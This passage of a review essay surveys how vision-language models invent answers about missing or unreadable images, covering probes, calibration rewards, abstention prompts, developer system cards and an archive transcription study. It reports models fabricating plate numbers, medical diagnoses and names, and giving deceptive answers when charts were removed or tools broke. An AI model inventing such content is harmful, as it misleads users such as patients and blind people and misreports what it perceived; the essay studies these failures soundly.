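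Control probes that received only the question or only the image scored about 48%, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they had just 300 questions for training and testing, while the main probes trained on 1,226. AI models also wrote and checked the questions. The checker kept an unanswerable question only if its confidence score was at least 0.8, which probably removed many borderline cases such as barely legible text.

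A bigger concern is that detectors trained on these questions hardly worked on another collection, UNK-VQA. Two detectors for the smaller Qwen model had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.93 on the original questions, but only 0.56 and 0.58 on UNK-VQA. When He and Chen also trained the model to write a token for "answer" or "abstain" before its reply, the share of right decisions rose from 56.7% to 86.3% on their own questions, but only from 50.6% to 55.4% on UNK-VQA.

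### Using the image is not the same as having enough of it

A natural way to check whether an image supports an answer is to remove the relevant part and see whether the answer changes. Kim, Song and Lim tried this in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026), using InstructBLIP, a 2023 model, and 10,000 examples from UNK-VQA. That dataset was built from ordinary questions about photographs by changing a few words, swapping the image, masking an object or copying one elsewhere, which left only some of the questions answerable.

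Kim and colleagues used software to locate the object relevant to each question and cover it with the image's average colour, then measured how far InstructBLIP's confidence in its original answer fell. The average fall was 0.143, compared with 0.026 when they covered a random area of the same size, so InstructBLIP was relying on the right part of the image. But the size of the fall did not predict whether the question was answerable (AUROC 0.5004, about chance).

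Suppose a model recognises a distant number plate as Brazilian from its shape and colours, and invents a number in the Brazilian format. Covering the plate would lower the model's confidence in that number, even though it could not read any of the characters. Attention has the same limitation, since P²-DPO found that a model can attend to the right place and still answer wrongly.

The other signals did little better. A separate model's estimate of how well the question matched the image had the highest AUROC, at 0.543, followed by InstructBLIP's own confidence at 0.539. A probe on the part that connects the vision encoder to the language model scored 0.521. A more flexible probe scored 0.772 on its training examples but 0.515 on new ones, so it had mostly memorised the training examples. If a user would tolerate 30% unanswerable questions among those the model accepts, the model could accept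 only 2.85% of all questions using its confidence.

The masking result is flawed because the software found a suitable object in only 54.7% of the test examples. The rest counted as no change, which pulls the AUROC towards 0.5. But this can't explain why the signals that needed no mask were weak.

It is less clear why Kim and colleagues found so little when He and Chen found so much. InstructBLIP is older, but UNK-VQA is probably part of the reason, because the Qwen detectors did badly on it. Many of its questions are unanswerable for reasons that have little to do with visibility: they have several plausible answers or need outside knowledge. Yet even on images with a masked object, the five signals that Kim and colleagues compared scored between 0.478 and 0.510. Training a probe on a recent model's response to UNK-VQA images and questions together would help settle this.

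### Answers that would be the same without the image

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to predict ungrounded answers from a model's internal activity. They tested two main models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, on questions from two medical collections and a set of college-level questions, once with the image and once without it. They labelled an answer ungrounded if the answers with and without the image agreed and used similar words. They labelled the answer with the image grounded if the model's response without the image was that it couldn't answer.

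GPT-4o-mini reworded each question four times. The main dataset kept only questions for which some wordings led to a grounded answer and others to an ungrounded one. A probe therefore had to distinguish grounded from ungrounded answers to nearly the same question about the same image, where guessing gives 50%.

| Classifier, tested on one collection at a time | Ovis2.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
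| Linear probe on activity with the image | 65–75% | 57–72% |
| Word counts in the answer (control) | 58–67% | 45–59% |
| Linear probe on the change caused by the image | 71–97% | 76–96% |

The linear probe beat the word counts on all three collections, though on one by less than two points. Without the matched wordings, the word counts beat the probe on all three, reaching up to 82%, so the matching was essential. Ben-Levi and colleagues also tried probes on individual attention components and reported the best test result, which makes those scores somewhat too high.

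The accuracies above 90% are harder to trust because the labels depend on what the model wrote without the image. That probe compares activity with and without the image, so if the recorded activity includes a reply such as "I can't see an image", it practically contains the label.

Probes on the vision encoder and the connector did not find the signal, so it seems to arise in the language model. It also may not apply to invented plate numbers. If a model makes up one number with the photograph and a different one without it, Ben-Levi and colleagues set the case aside as ambiguous because the answers disagree.

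Internal activity seems to contain information about invented objects that a model's stated confidence leaves out. *CLOSE* (2026) compared objects that models rated as similarly likely to be present. Stated confidence alone separated real from invented objects with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.77, and adding internal activity raised this to between 0.65 and 0.86. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026), however, probes of internal activity beat ordinary output confidence in only 7 of 12 comparisons. Acting on an internal signal is a further problem, since pushing internal activity towards refusal had only a modest effect when Suresh and colleagues tried it.

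### Rewarding honest confidence

Training can also make a model state its confidence and reward it for being honest. VL-Calibration, by Xiao and colleagues, does this with reinforcement learning:

1. The model describes the image, reasons about the question and answers. It then gives two scores from 0 to 10, one for its confidence in what it saw and one for its confidence in its reasoning.
2. The software rescales both to between 0 and 1 and combines them as $c = 2c_vc_r/(c_v+c_r)$, where $c_v$ is visual confidence and $c_r$ is reasoning confidence. This harmonic mean stays low if either score is low. Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.5.
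3. The model processes its description again with a random 80% of the image patches masked. $D$ measures how much its probabilities for each next token change, averaged over the description. $H$ is the average entropy with the full image, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token. The visual certainty score is essentially $\log(D/H)$, so it is high when the description depends on the image and the model hardly hesitates.
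4. The software rescales this score to a number $s$ between 0 and 1, relative to the other answers in the same training batch.

With $a = 1$ for a right answer and $a = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a - 2(c-a)^2 - 0.4(c_v-s)^2.$$

Training also penalizes tokens with low visual certainty up to 10% more when an answer does worse than other answers to the same question.

The squared terms are Brier penalties, and they make honesty the best policy. Suppose the model reads a blurred digit correctly 20% of the time. If it states a confidence of $c$, its average penalty, before weighting, is

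$$0.2(1-c)^2 + 0.8c^2 = (c-0.2)^2 + 0.16.$$

When the model has a 20% chance of being right, its expected penalty is lowest, at 0.16, if it states a confidence $c$ of exactly 0.2. Stating 90% raises the penalty to 0.65, and stating 0% raises it to 0.20. For any chance $p$ of being right, the expected penalty is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, so the best confidence to state is always $p$. This result depends on squaring the distance between $c$ and the outcome. Without squaring, the expected penalty would be 0.32 for stating 20% and only 0.20 for stating 0%, so the model would learn to state 0%.

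The weight of 2 on this penalty also affects when the model should guess. If a guess has probability $p$ of being correct and the model states confidence $p$, the first two terms give an average reward of $p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, gets 0. If grading counts "I can't read it" as wrong, the model does better to decline with zero confidence than to guess at such a digit and report its true confidence. But an absurd plate number with zero confidence gets the same reward, so the reward never favours abstaining over giving an answer that is certain to be wrong.

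Xiao and colleagues measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Across thirteen benchmarks, this error fell from 0.421 to 0.098 for Qwen3-VL-4B, while accuracy rose from 51.6% to 72.7%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the error fell from 0.401 to 0.071 and accuracy rose from 61.0% to 76.1%.

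Much of this improvement doesn't come from the visual signal. RLCR, an earlier method with a single confidence score and a Brier penalty, already reduced the smaller model's error to 0.167. Splitting the score in two made almost no difference (0.164). Adding the visual certainty score reduced the error to 0.121, but using entropy alone reduced it to 0.119. The masking test did help the model give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, raising the AUROC from 0.723 to 0.751.

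The trained model did notice missing images. Xiao and colleagues removed the pictures from a set of mathematics questions and compared average confidence:

| Model | With the image | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B before training | 93% | 70% |
| RLCR | 94% | 53% |
| VL-Calibration | 83% | 22% |

After training, visual confidence in hand-checked answers averaged 0.79 when the model had perceived the image correctly and 0.36 when it hadn't, compared with 0.91 and 0.74 before. Confident mistakes still came mainly from visual details the model had invented or misperceived.

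### Why a tiny detail can escape the certainty score

The certainty score averages over the whole description, and a distant plate takes up only a few tokens of it. For illustration, suppose a description has 100 tokens, seven of which give the plate number, and that $D = 2$ and $H = 0.2$ for everything the model sees clearly.

| What the model does with the plate | $D$ for the plate | $H$ for the plate | Score for the plate alone | Score for the whole description |
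|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads it | 2 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Guesses and hesitates | 0.05 | 2 | −3.7 | 1.7 |
| Guesses confidently | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 2.3 |

Masking barely changes the plate tokens in either kind of guess, because the image never determined them. If the model hesitates, high entropy correctly lowers the score further. But a confident language prior gives low entropy, which offsets the low $D$. A familiar dose on a blurred medicine bottle could trigger such confidence, though a random plate number may not. In a full description, the confident guess is then almost undetectable, because its score before rounding is only 0.02 below that of a correct reading.

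Models often give the same answer after image detail is lost. Zhou and colleagues, who tested models on the three-legged ostrich, also blurred benchmark images in steps and found that a substantial share of answers stayed the same through all seven levels of blur. $D$ can also be high when the model has read nothing. If the model inferred the plate's format from the car around it, masking would change its guess and raise $D$. Kim and colleagues found this problem.

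Scoring only the tokens that answer the question would fix the averaging, and masking only the plate would test the right region. Neither change would fix the trade-off between $D$ and $H$, because the score is a ratio. A minimum value for $D$ would help with confident priors, but not with guesses that depend on visible surroundings.

The scores are also relative to the batch, so if every photograph in a batch had an unreadable plate, about half of the descriptions would still score above average. The Brier penalty would then train the model to estimate a misleading score accurately. The penalty based on right and wrong answers could correct the combined confidence, but only if the training questions ask about such details.

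Xiao and colleagues checked the certainty score by having Gemini 3 Pro judge whether 1,500 descriptions were correct. The score separated correct from incorrect descriptions with an AUROC of 0.746, better than the alternatives they tried. This supports using the score for descriptions in general, but a judge that misses small details can't show whether the score detects errors in them.

### Lowering confidence as the image degrades

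Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, compare confidence between answers instead of estimating certainty. One part of their loss penalises the model unless its right answers get at least 5 percentage points more confidence than its wrong answers to the same question. Another compares a clean image with a degraded copy:

$$\max\big(0,\; c_{\text{degraded}} - c_{\text{clean}} + m + \alpha s\big),$$

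where $s$ is now the severity of the damage, $m$ is a minimum gap and $\alpha$ makes the required gap grow with severity. Training used eight kinds of damage to the whole image, mostly at mild levels. The table compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Training | Accuracy, clean / severe damage | Calibration error, clean / severe damage |
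|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Ordinary | 52.7% / 50.0% | 0.319 / 0.342 |
| | Both new losses | 59.0% / 56.8% | 0.287 / 0.302 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ordinary | 63.0% / 61.8% | 0.323 / 0.340 |
| | Both new losses | 64.3% / 62.4% | 0.270 / 0.294 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Ordinary | 43.7% / 43.6% | 0.354 / 0.364 |
| | Both new losses | 55.2% / 53.3% | 0.303 / 0.320 |

Calibration improved on both clean and damaged images but remained poor. Both losses constrain only differences in confidence, so a model that assigns 90% confidence to its right answers and 84% to its wrong ones incurs no ranking penalty.

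Severe damage hardly reduced accuracy, so most answers can't have depended on the detail it removed. These benchmarks therefore can't show whether confidence falls when a needed detail disappears. For both larger models, the extra calibration error caused by damage grew slightly after training, from 0.017 to 0.024 for Qwen and from 0.010 to 0.017 for InternVL. The method seems to have improved confidence in general more than it tied confidence to image quality.

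The degraded-image loss has two problems with small details. First, a slight blur can erase a distant plate number but leave the colour of the car obvious, yet the loss requires the same drop in confidence for questions about either. Second, if the plate is unreadable even in the clean image, well-calibrated confidence is near zero for both images, so the model can reduce the loss only by becoming more confident about the clean one. Heavier damage doesn't help, because training at a fixed severity of 0.6 or more on a scale from 0 to 1 worsened calibration at every level tested.

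*VES-RFT*, by Hou, Li and colleagues, measures the model's uncertainty with and without the image and rewards the change that the image causes. A second reward checks whether the objects the model mentions are in the image. Neither reward trains the model to state its confidence. On LLaVA-7B, the method cut the share of captions with an invented object by 12.8 points and raised POPE accuracy by 4.92%.

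This makes sense for objects, because the second reward can detect when a model becomes certain of something false. It may not detect a false detail of a real object. Suppose four doses are equally plausible for a medicine bottle, which gives an entropy of 1.39. If the model can't read the label and stays undecided, its entropy doesn't change when it receives the photograph. If it instead settles on one dose with 97% probability, its entropy falls to 0.17. Assuming the reward grows as the image makes the model more certain, the model gets a higher reward for inventing a dose than for staying undecided, and the object check doesn't detect the error because the bottle exists.

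### Details of graded size

None of these studies of probes and confidence rewards shrank a detail step by step to see when the internal signal or trained confidence changed. Among the training studies, *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (2025) came closest. It added noise of varying strength to the relevant object rather than the whole image, assigned a target confidence to each noise level, and used the results for both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. But the target depends on the amount of noise, not on whether the model can still recognise the object.

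Vohra and Xu printed their test codes at ten sizes and also asked the models whether they could read them. When the letters were less than half the size a model needed to read the code, the models rarely claimed to have read it. Since their replies changed with the size of the text, their internal states must have changed too, at least when the question explicitly allowed for unreadable text.

Recording the model's internal activity during the same test would show whether a probe can find the point where reading fails. Training the probe on printed codes and testing it on real number plates would show whether it detects missing characters or just small labels on a grey background. Running that test before and after preference optimization could show whether training on guesses erases the signal or only stops the model from acting on it.

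## What released models do when the evidence is missing

Probes require access to a model's internal activity, which the companies behind the most widely used models don't provide. But anyone can ask such a model about a picture that was never attached, or one too damaged to read. These tests can't show which stage of training caused the answer, because a released model has been through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and often further reinforcement learning, and outsiders rarely get to test the versions in between.

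### Questions about images nobody sent

For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them to models without any images. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro answered that it was BYR 3342, from Texas. When asked to estimate the size of a crowd, it gave a count of 98 people.

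GPT-5 then judged every reply, counting it as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. This measure can understate guessing, because "Possibly BYR 3342" would not count even though the number is invented. It can also overstate guessing, because a model that refused for another reason, such as a policy against medical diagnosis, might not mention the image.

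With no added prompt, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to base all statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most of the models reached 90 to 100%. Developers often use instructions like this because they improve accuracy when there is an image. With no image, the instruction seems to have led the models to respond as if there were evidence to describe.

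Telling the models that the message had one attachment also raised the rate sharply. Models noticed missing images more often in ordinary chat apps than through developers' programming interfaces, but mentioning an attachment removed most of that advantage. This is worrying because when an upload fails, the surrounding software may still report that a file is attached.

Asadi and colleagues tested what Gemini 3 Pro invents in medicine by telling it that an image was attached, when none was, and asking for a final diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image: skin moles, heart traces, brain scans, chest X-rays and tissue slides. "Normal" and no diagnosis were both among the most common responses, but diseases taken together were more common. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

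The prompt may have caused part of this skew. It was worded as a demand for a diagnosis of "my" scan, and people who write such messages are probably more likely than average to be ill. An invented clean result could be equally dangerous, because the patient might not see a doctor. In a published example, GPT-5 wrote a full report on a nonexistent chest X-ray and listed no abnormalities.

A model that invents an image can still answer correctly. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six popular benchmarks, four models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. Rewarding right answers on such questions would therefore often reward a model for ignoring the picture.

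A model may also rely on its language prior when it has the image. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, then tested the models on the rest with images included. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% on the full set to 15.4% on the remaining questions, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The model had guessed wrong on all the remaining questions without the image, so if it keeps those guesses after receiving the image, it will score below chance. Difficulty alone should not push a model below random guessing, though the questions may also be hard.

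### What developers report

The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that earlier models would invent answers when a user asked about an unavailable image. To train GPT-5's reasoning version to admit that an image was missing, OpenAI removed important content from some training requests and rewarded the model for saying it could not complete the task. It also rewarded such admissions when tools were broken or coding tasks were impossible.

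| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers about charts that had been removed | 87% | 9% |
| Deceptive answers when the browsing tool was broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive answers in coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Unanswerable questions declined (AbstentionBench) | 44% | 53% |

This is the closest that any developer's report here comes to linking a released model's behaviour to a training step, though it isn't proof, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. The results are consistent with such a link. Deceptive answers fell by between two thirds and nine tenths on the three tests that resemble the new training, while the score on AbstentionBench, a broad collection of questions without good answers, improved by only nine points. Similarly, a model that Ahmed and colleagues trained to decline questions about blank images still answered questions about mismatched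 ones. Training a model to say that a chart is missing may do little to help it decline when a plate is present but unreadable.

The 9% also differs from the rates in *Mirage*, which tested GPT-5 too, but the two results don't contradict each other because the questions, reasoning settings and definitions of failure were different. A user can therefore infer little from a single "missing images" figure about failure rates on another set of questions.

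The improvement did not last in every setting. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), on GPT-5.2, reports that the new reasoning model was at first more likely than earlier ones to invent answers about missing images. This was partly because some prompts demanded a strict format, such as "Only output an integer", and the model followed the format even when an honest reply would have required breaking it.

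When the charts were present and Python was available, GPT-5.2 answered 88.7% of questions correctly on the same benchmark that OpenAI had also tested with the charts removed, compared with 80.3% for GPT-5.1, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*. A model can therefore get better at reading images while becoming less likely to report that one is missing. Developers who need a strict format can reduce the conflict between format and honesty by allowing a value for "unreadable". Without one, raters or automatic graders that insist on an integer will reward an invented number over a sentence saying that the image can't be read.

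These tests deliberately provoke failures. In real traffic before release, OpenAI's monitors flagged 1.6% of GPT-5.2's responses as deceptive, but that figure covers every kind of deception and is mostly unrelated to images.

Newer reports offer less direct evidence on vision. The image evaluation in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) checks whether the model responds safely to forbidden requests, and the hallucination evaluation uses conversations in which users had reported factual errors. In a more relevant test, the search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed to acknowledge this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates much less than Sonnet 4.6, but this finding isn't specific to images.

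### Fluent text from unreadable pages

Missing images are an artificial test for a company that digitises old paper, because its models receive the page but can't read all of it. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 systems on 175 pages from the Berrutti archive, most of which dates from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. The pages are mostly typewritten, and the microfilm scans are pure black and white with heavy noise. Historians and human rights investigators use the archive to establish what happened to particular people, so a wrong name matters more than a misspelt verb.

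The standard measure is the character error rate, which is the number of single-character edits needed to correct a transcription, divided by the length of the correct text, so every character counts equally.

| System | Type | Median error rate | Mean error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, with reasoning | General vision-language model | 1.72% | 11.17% |
| Qwen 3.6, without reasoning | General vision-language model | 2.01% | 9.19% |
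| Surya-OCR | Vision-language model for documents | 4.00% | 8.87% |
| DocTR | Traditional text recognition | 5.74% | 10.23% |
| Tesseract | Traditional text recognition | 11.86% | 20.92% |

Qwen is clearly the best on a typical page, but it fails badly on a few. Those pages raise its mean error far above its median, and by the mean it is slightly worse than DocTR. In the worst failures, which are easy to notice, models skipped large parts of a page or got stuck repeating the same text, often after a long row of dots.

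Invented text is harder to catch because it barely raises the error rate. On a hypothetical page of 2,000 characters, an error rate of 1.72%, the best median in the study, allows 34 wrong characters. Replacing an eight-letter surname with a different one takes at most eight edits, or 0.4%, so a transcription could contain four wrong surnames and still match that score. DocTR's errors tend to produce misspelt words, which readers can notice, whereas a fluent wrong name looks like a correct one.

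Gardella and colleagues found several inventions of this kind. Models swapped one person's name for another's, swapped one country for another, and added names to lists. Most of the replaced words were clearly legible, so the main problem was not perception, and training a model to abstain on illegible text would not fix it.

Other invented text did come from areas where no text was recoverable. Models that accepted free-form instructions were told not to invent missing text and to mark unreadable passages as "[ilegible]". Yet most of the models shown wrote plausible words for one region that nobody could read. The words differed between models, which is good evidence that they came from the models' language priors and not from faint traces in the scan.

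The study gives examples of these errors but not the number of illegible passages each model filled in. It also covers only systems that run locally, because of the archive's privacy rules. Commercial models may do better, though GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored poorly on the damaged documents that He and colleagues used.

### When the prompt presses models to abstain

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) found in *Knowing When Not to Answer* that models abstain much more when a prompt pushes them to. They tested models on 2,079 questions from two existing collections, one of university science questions with pictures and one of questions about long documents. They made 942 of the questions unanswerable by damaging the evidence or changing the question.

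Two vision-language models checked whether each altered question could be answered. Questions that both labeled unanswerable were kept, and people settled disagreements. Models from the same families as the two checkers then answered nearly all of these questions under the standard prompt, even though it allowed them to abstain. A second prompt warned of consequences for wrong answers.

| Model | Questions | Unanswerable questions declined, standard prompt / warning | Answerable questions right, standard prompt / warning |
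|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Science | 1.2% / 41.7% | 60.7% / 59.7% |
| | Documents | 17.0% / 71.2% | 67.3% / 64.6% |
| GPT-5 | Science | 4.9% / 37.2% | 68.3% / 61.8% |
| | Documents | 2.0% / 53.5% | 62.9% / 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Science | 4.0% / 18.2% | 50.0% / 47.3% |
| | Documents | 3.6% / 37.9% | 58.2% / 59.8% |

The warning can't have improved the models' perception, so they must already have had some information about which questions were unanswerable. The standard prompt didn't lead them to use it. Madhusudhan and colleagues counted abstentions by searching for set phrases, so a reply that declined to answer and then guessed might have counted as an abstention.

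When the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to consider what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding whether to answer, it declined more of the unanswerable science questions (62.8%) and got more of the answerable ones right (64.3%) than it did with the warning. On documents, the same prompt raised abstention to 82.8% but cut accuracy to 46.4%, so it isn't a general solution.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated confidence was also less useful for pictures than for documents. Madhusudhan and colleagues asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. On the science questions, treating only the lowest rating as an abstention caught 14 of 253 unanswerable questions, and raising the cut-off discarded too many correct answers. On documents, a cut-off of 4 caught 76.6% of the unanswerable questions, and the model still got 60.1% of the answerable ones right.

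Adding a second AI agent to check the first one's answer led to far more abstentions but made accuracy on answerable questions much worse. With this checker and the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 82.9% of the unanswerable science questions, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 60.7% to 38.2%. GPT-5's accuracy fell less, from 68.3% to 53.6%, but it declined only 61.7% of the unanswerable questions. Letting the agents argue for up to three rounds didn't help. More checking mostly made the system more cautious, not much better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

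### Why a tiny detail is the harder test

The kind of damage made a large difference. Madhusudhan and colleagues broke down the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the warning and step-by-step reasoning:

| What made the question unanswerable | Declined |
|---|---|
| Science: the question asks for something the image can't show | 78.5% |
| Science: the image is very dark, heavily blurred or crossed by bars | 43.3% |
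| Science: parts of the image are masked or cropped away | 26.2% |
| Documents: pages or text are hidden | 86.4% |
| Documents: numbers or tables are corrupted | 71.4% |
| Documents: an added note contradicts the evidence | 37.6% |

The science categories contain only 60 to 80 questions each, so small differences mean little, but these differences are large. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when something is obviously wrong and otherwise try to work with what is left. A strange question is recognizable from its text, but a photograph with half of it cropped off can look like an intact photograph of something else. Conspicuous blur can also be easy to notice. When they used stated confidence to decide when to abstain in the document set, a blurred figure was the easiest kind of damage to detect, at 96.4%.

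A missing image is about as obvious as missing evidence can be, whereas a number plate too distant to read has none of the same warning signs. A model that invents a plate number without any photograph has failed to act on an easily detected signal, while one that invents it from a distant blur may not have detected the problem. Passing the missing-image test is therefore weak evidence that a model will report that it can't read small text.

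Models can sometimes tell that tiny text is unreadable, though, as Vohra and Xu found with printed codes. The most dangerous sizes are probably those just too small for a model to read in full, where it can make out some characters and guess the rest.

Recent models can receive much finer image detail than those of 2023. Recent Claude models would receive the plate in the street photograph at about 111 by 28 pixels, compared with 17 by 4 for LLaVA-1.5. The car would have to be 6.6 times as far away for Claude to receive its plate at that smaller size. Models have also become better at interpreting the images they receive. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* notes that leading models struggled until recently with simple tasks such as reading an analogue clock.

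Sharper input changes which details remain unreadable. At 6.6 times the distance, the plate is only about 30 by 8 pixels in the original file, so a crop might make it barely legible. At twice that distance, it is 15 by 4 pixels, so a crop doesn't help much and a human rater can't make out much either. As models receive more of each photograph, fewer details are visible only to the rater, and a larger share of the remaining failures involve details that nobody can read. This makes the raters' job simpler, because they can also see that the detail is unreadable.

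A zoom tool helps only if the model doubts its guess enough to use it and reports honestly when the crop fails. The tests with broken browsing and search tools suggest that newer models report failures more honestly than older ones, but those failures are usually explicit, such as an error message from a browser. A crop of an unreadable plate looks like a successful result because the tool still returns a larger picture.

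Blind users often can't check the photograph for an invented number as sighted users can, and they may not know that a medicine bottle is half out of the frame or that the upload failed. A useful answer has to tell them which problem occurred, because they might need to send the image again, turn the bottle or move the camera closer. On the science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst in the category that included images with half cut away, which resemble photographs taken by someone who can't see where the camera is pointing.
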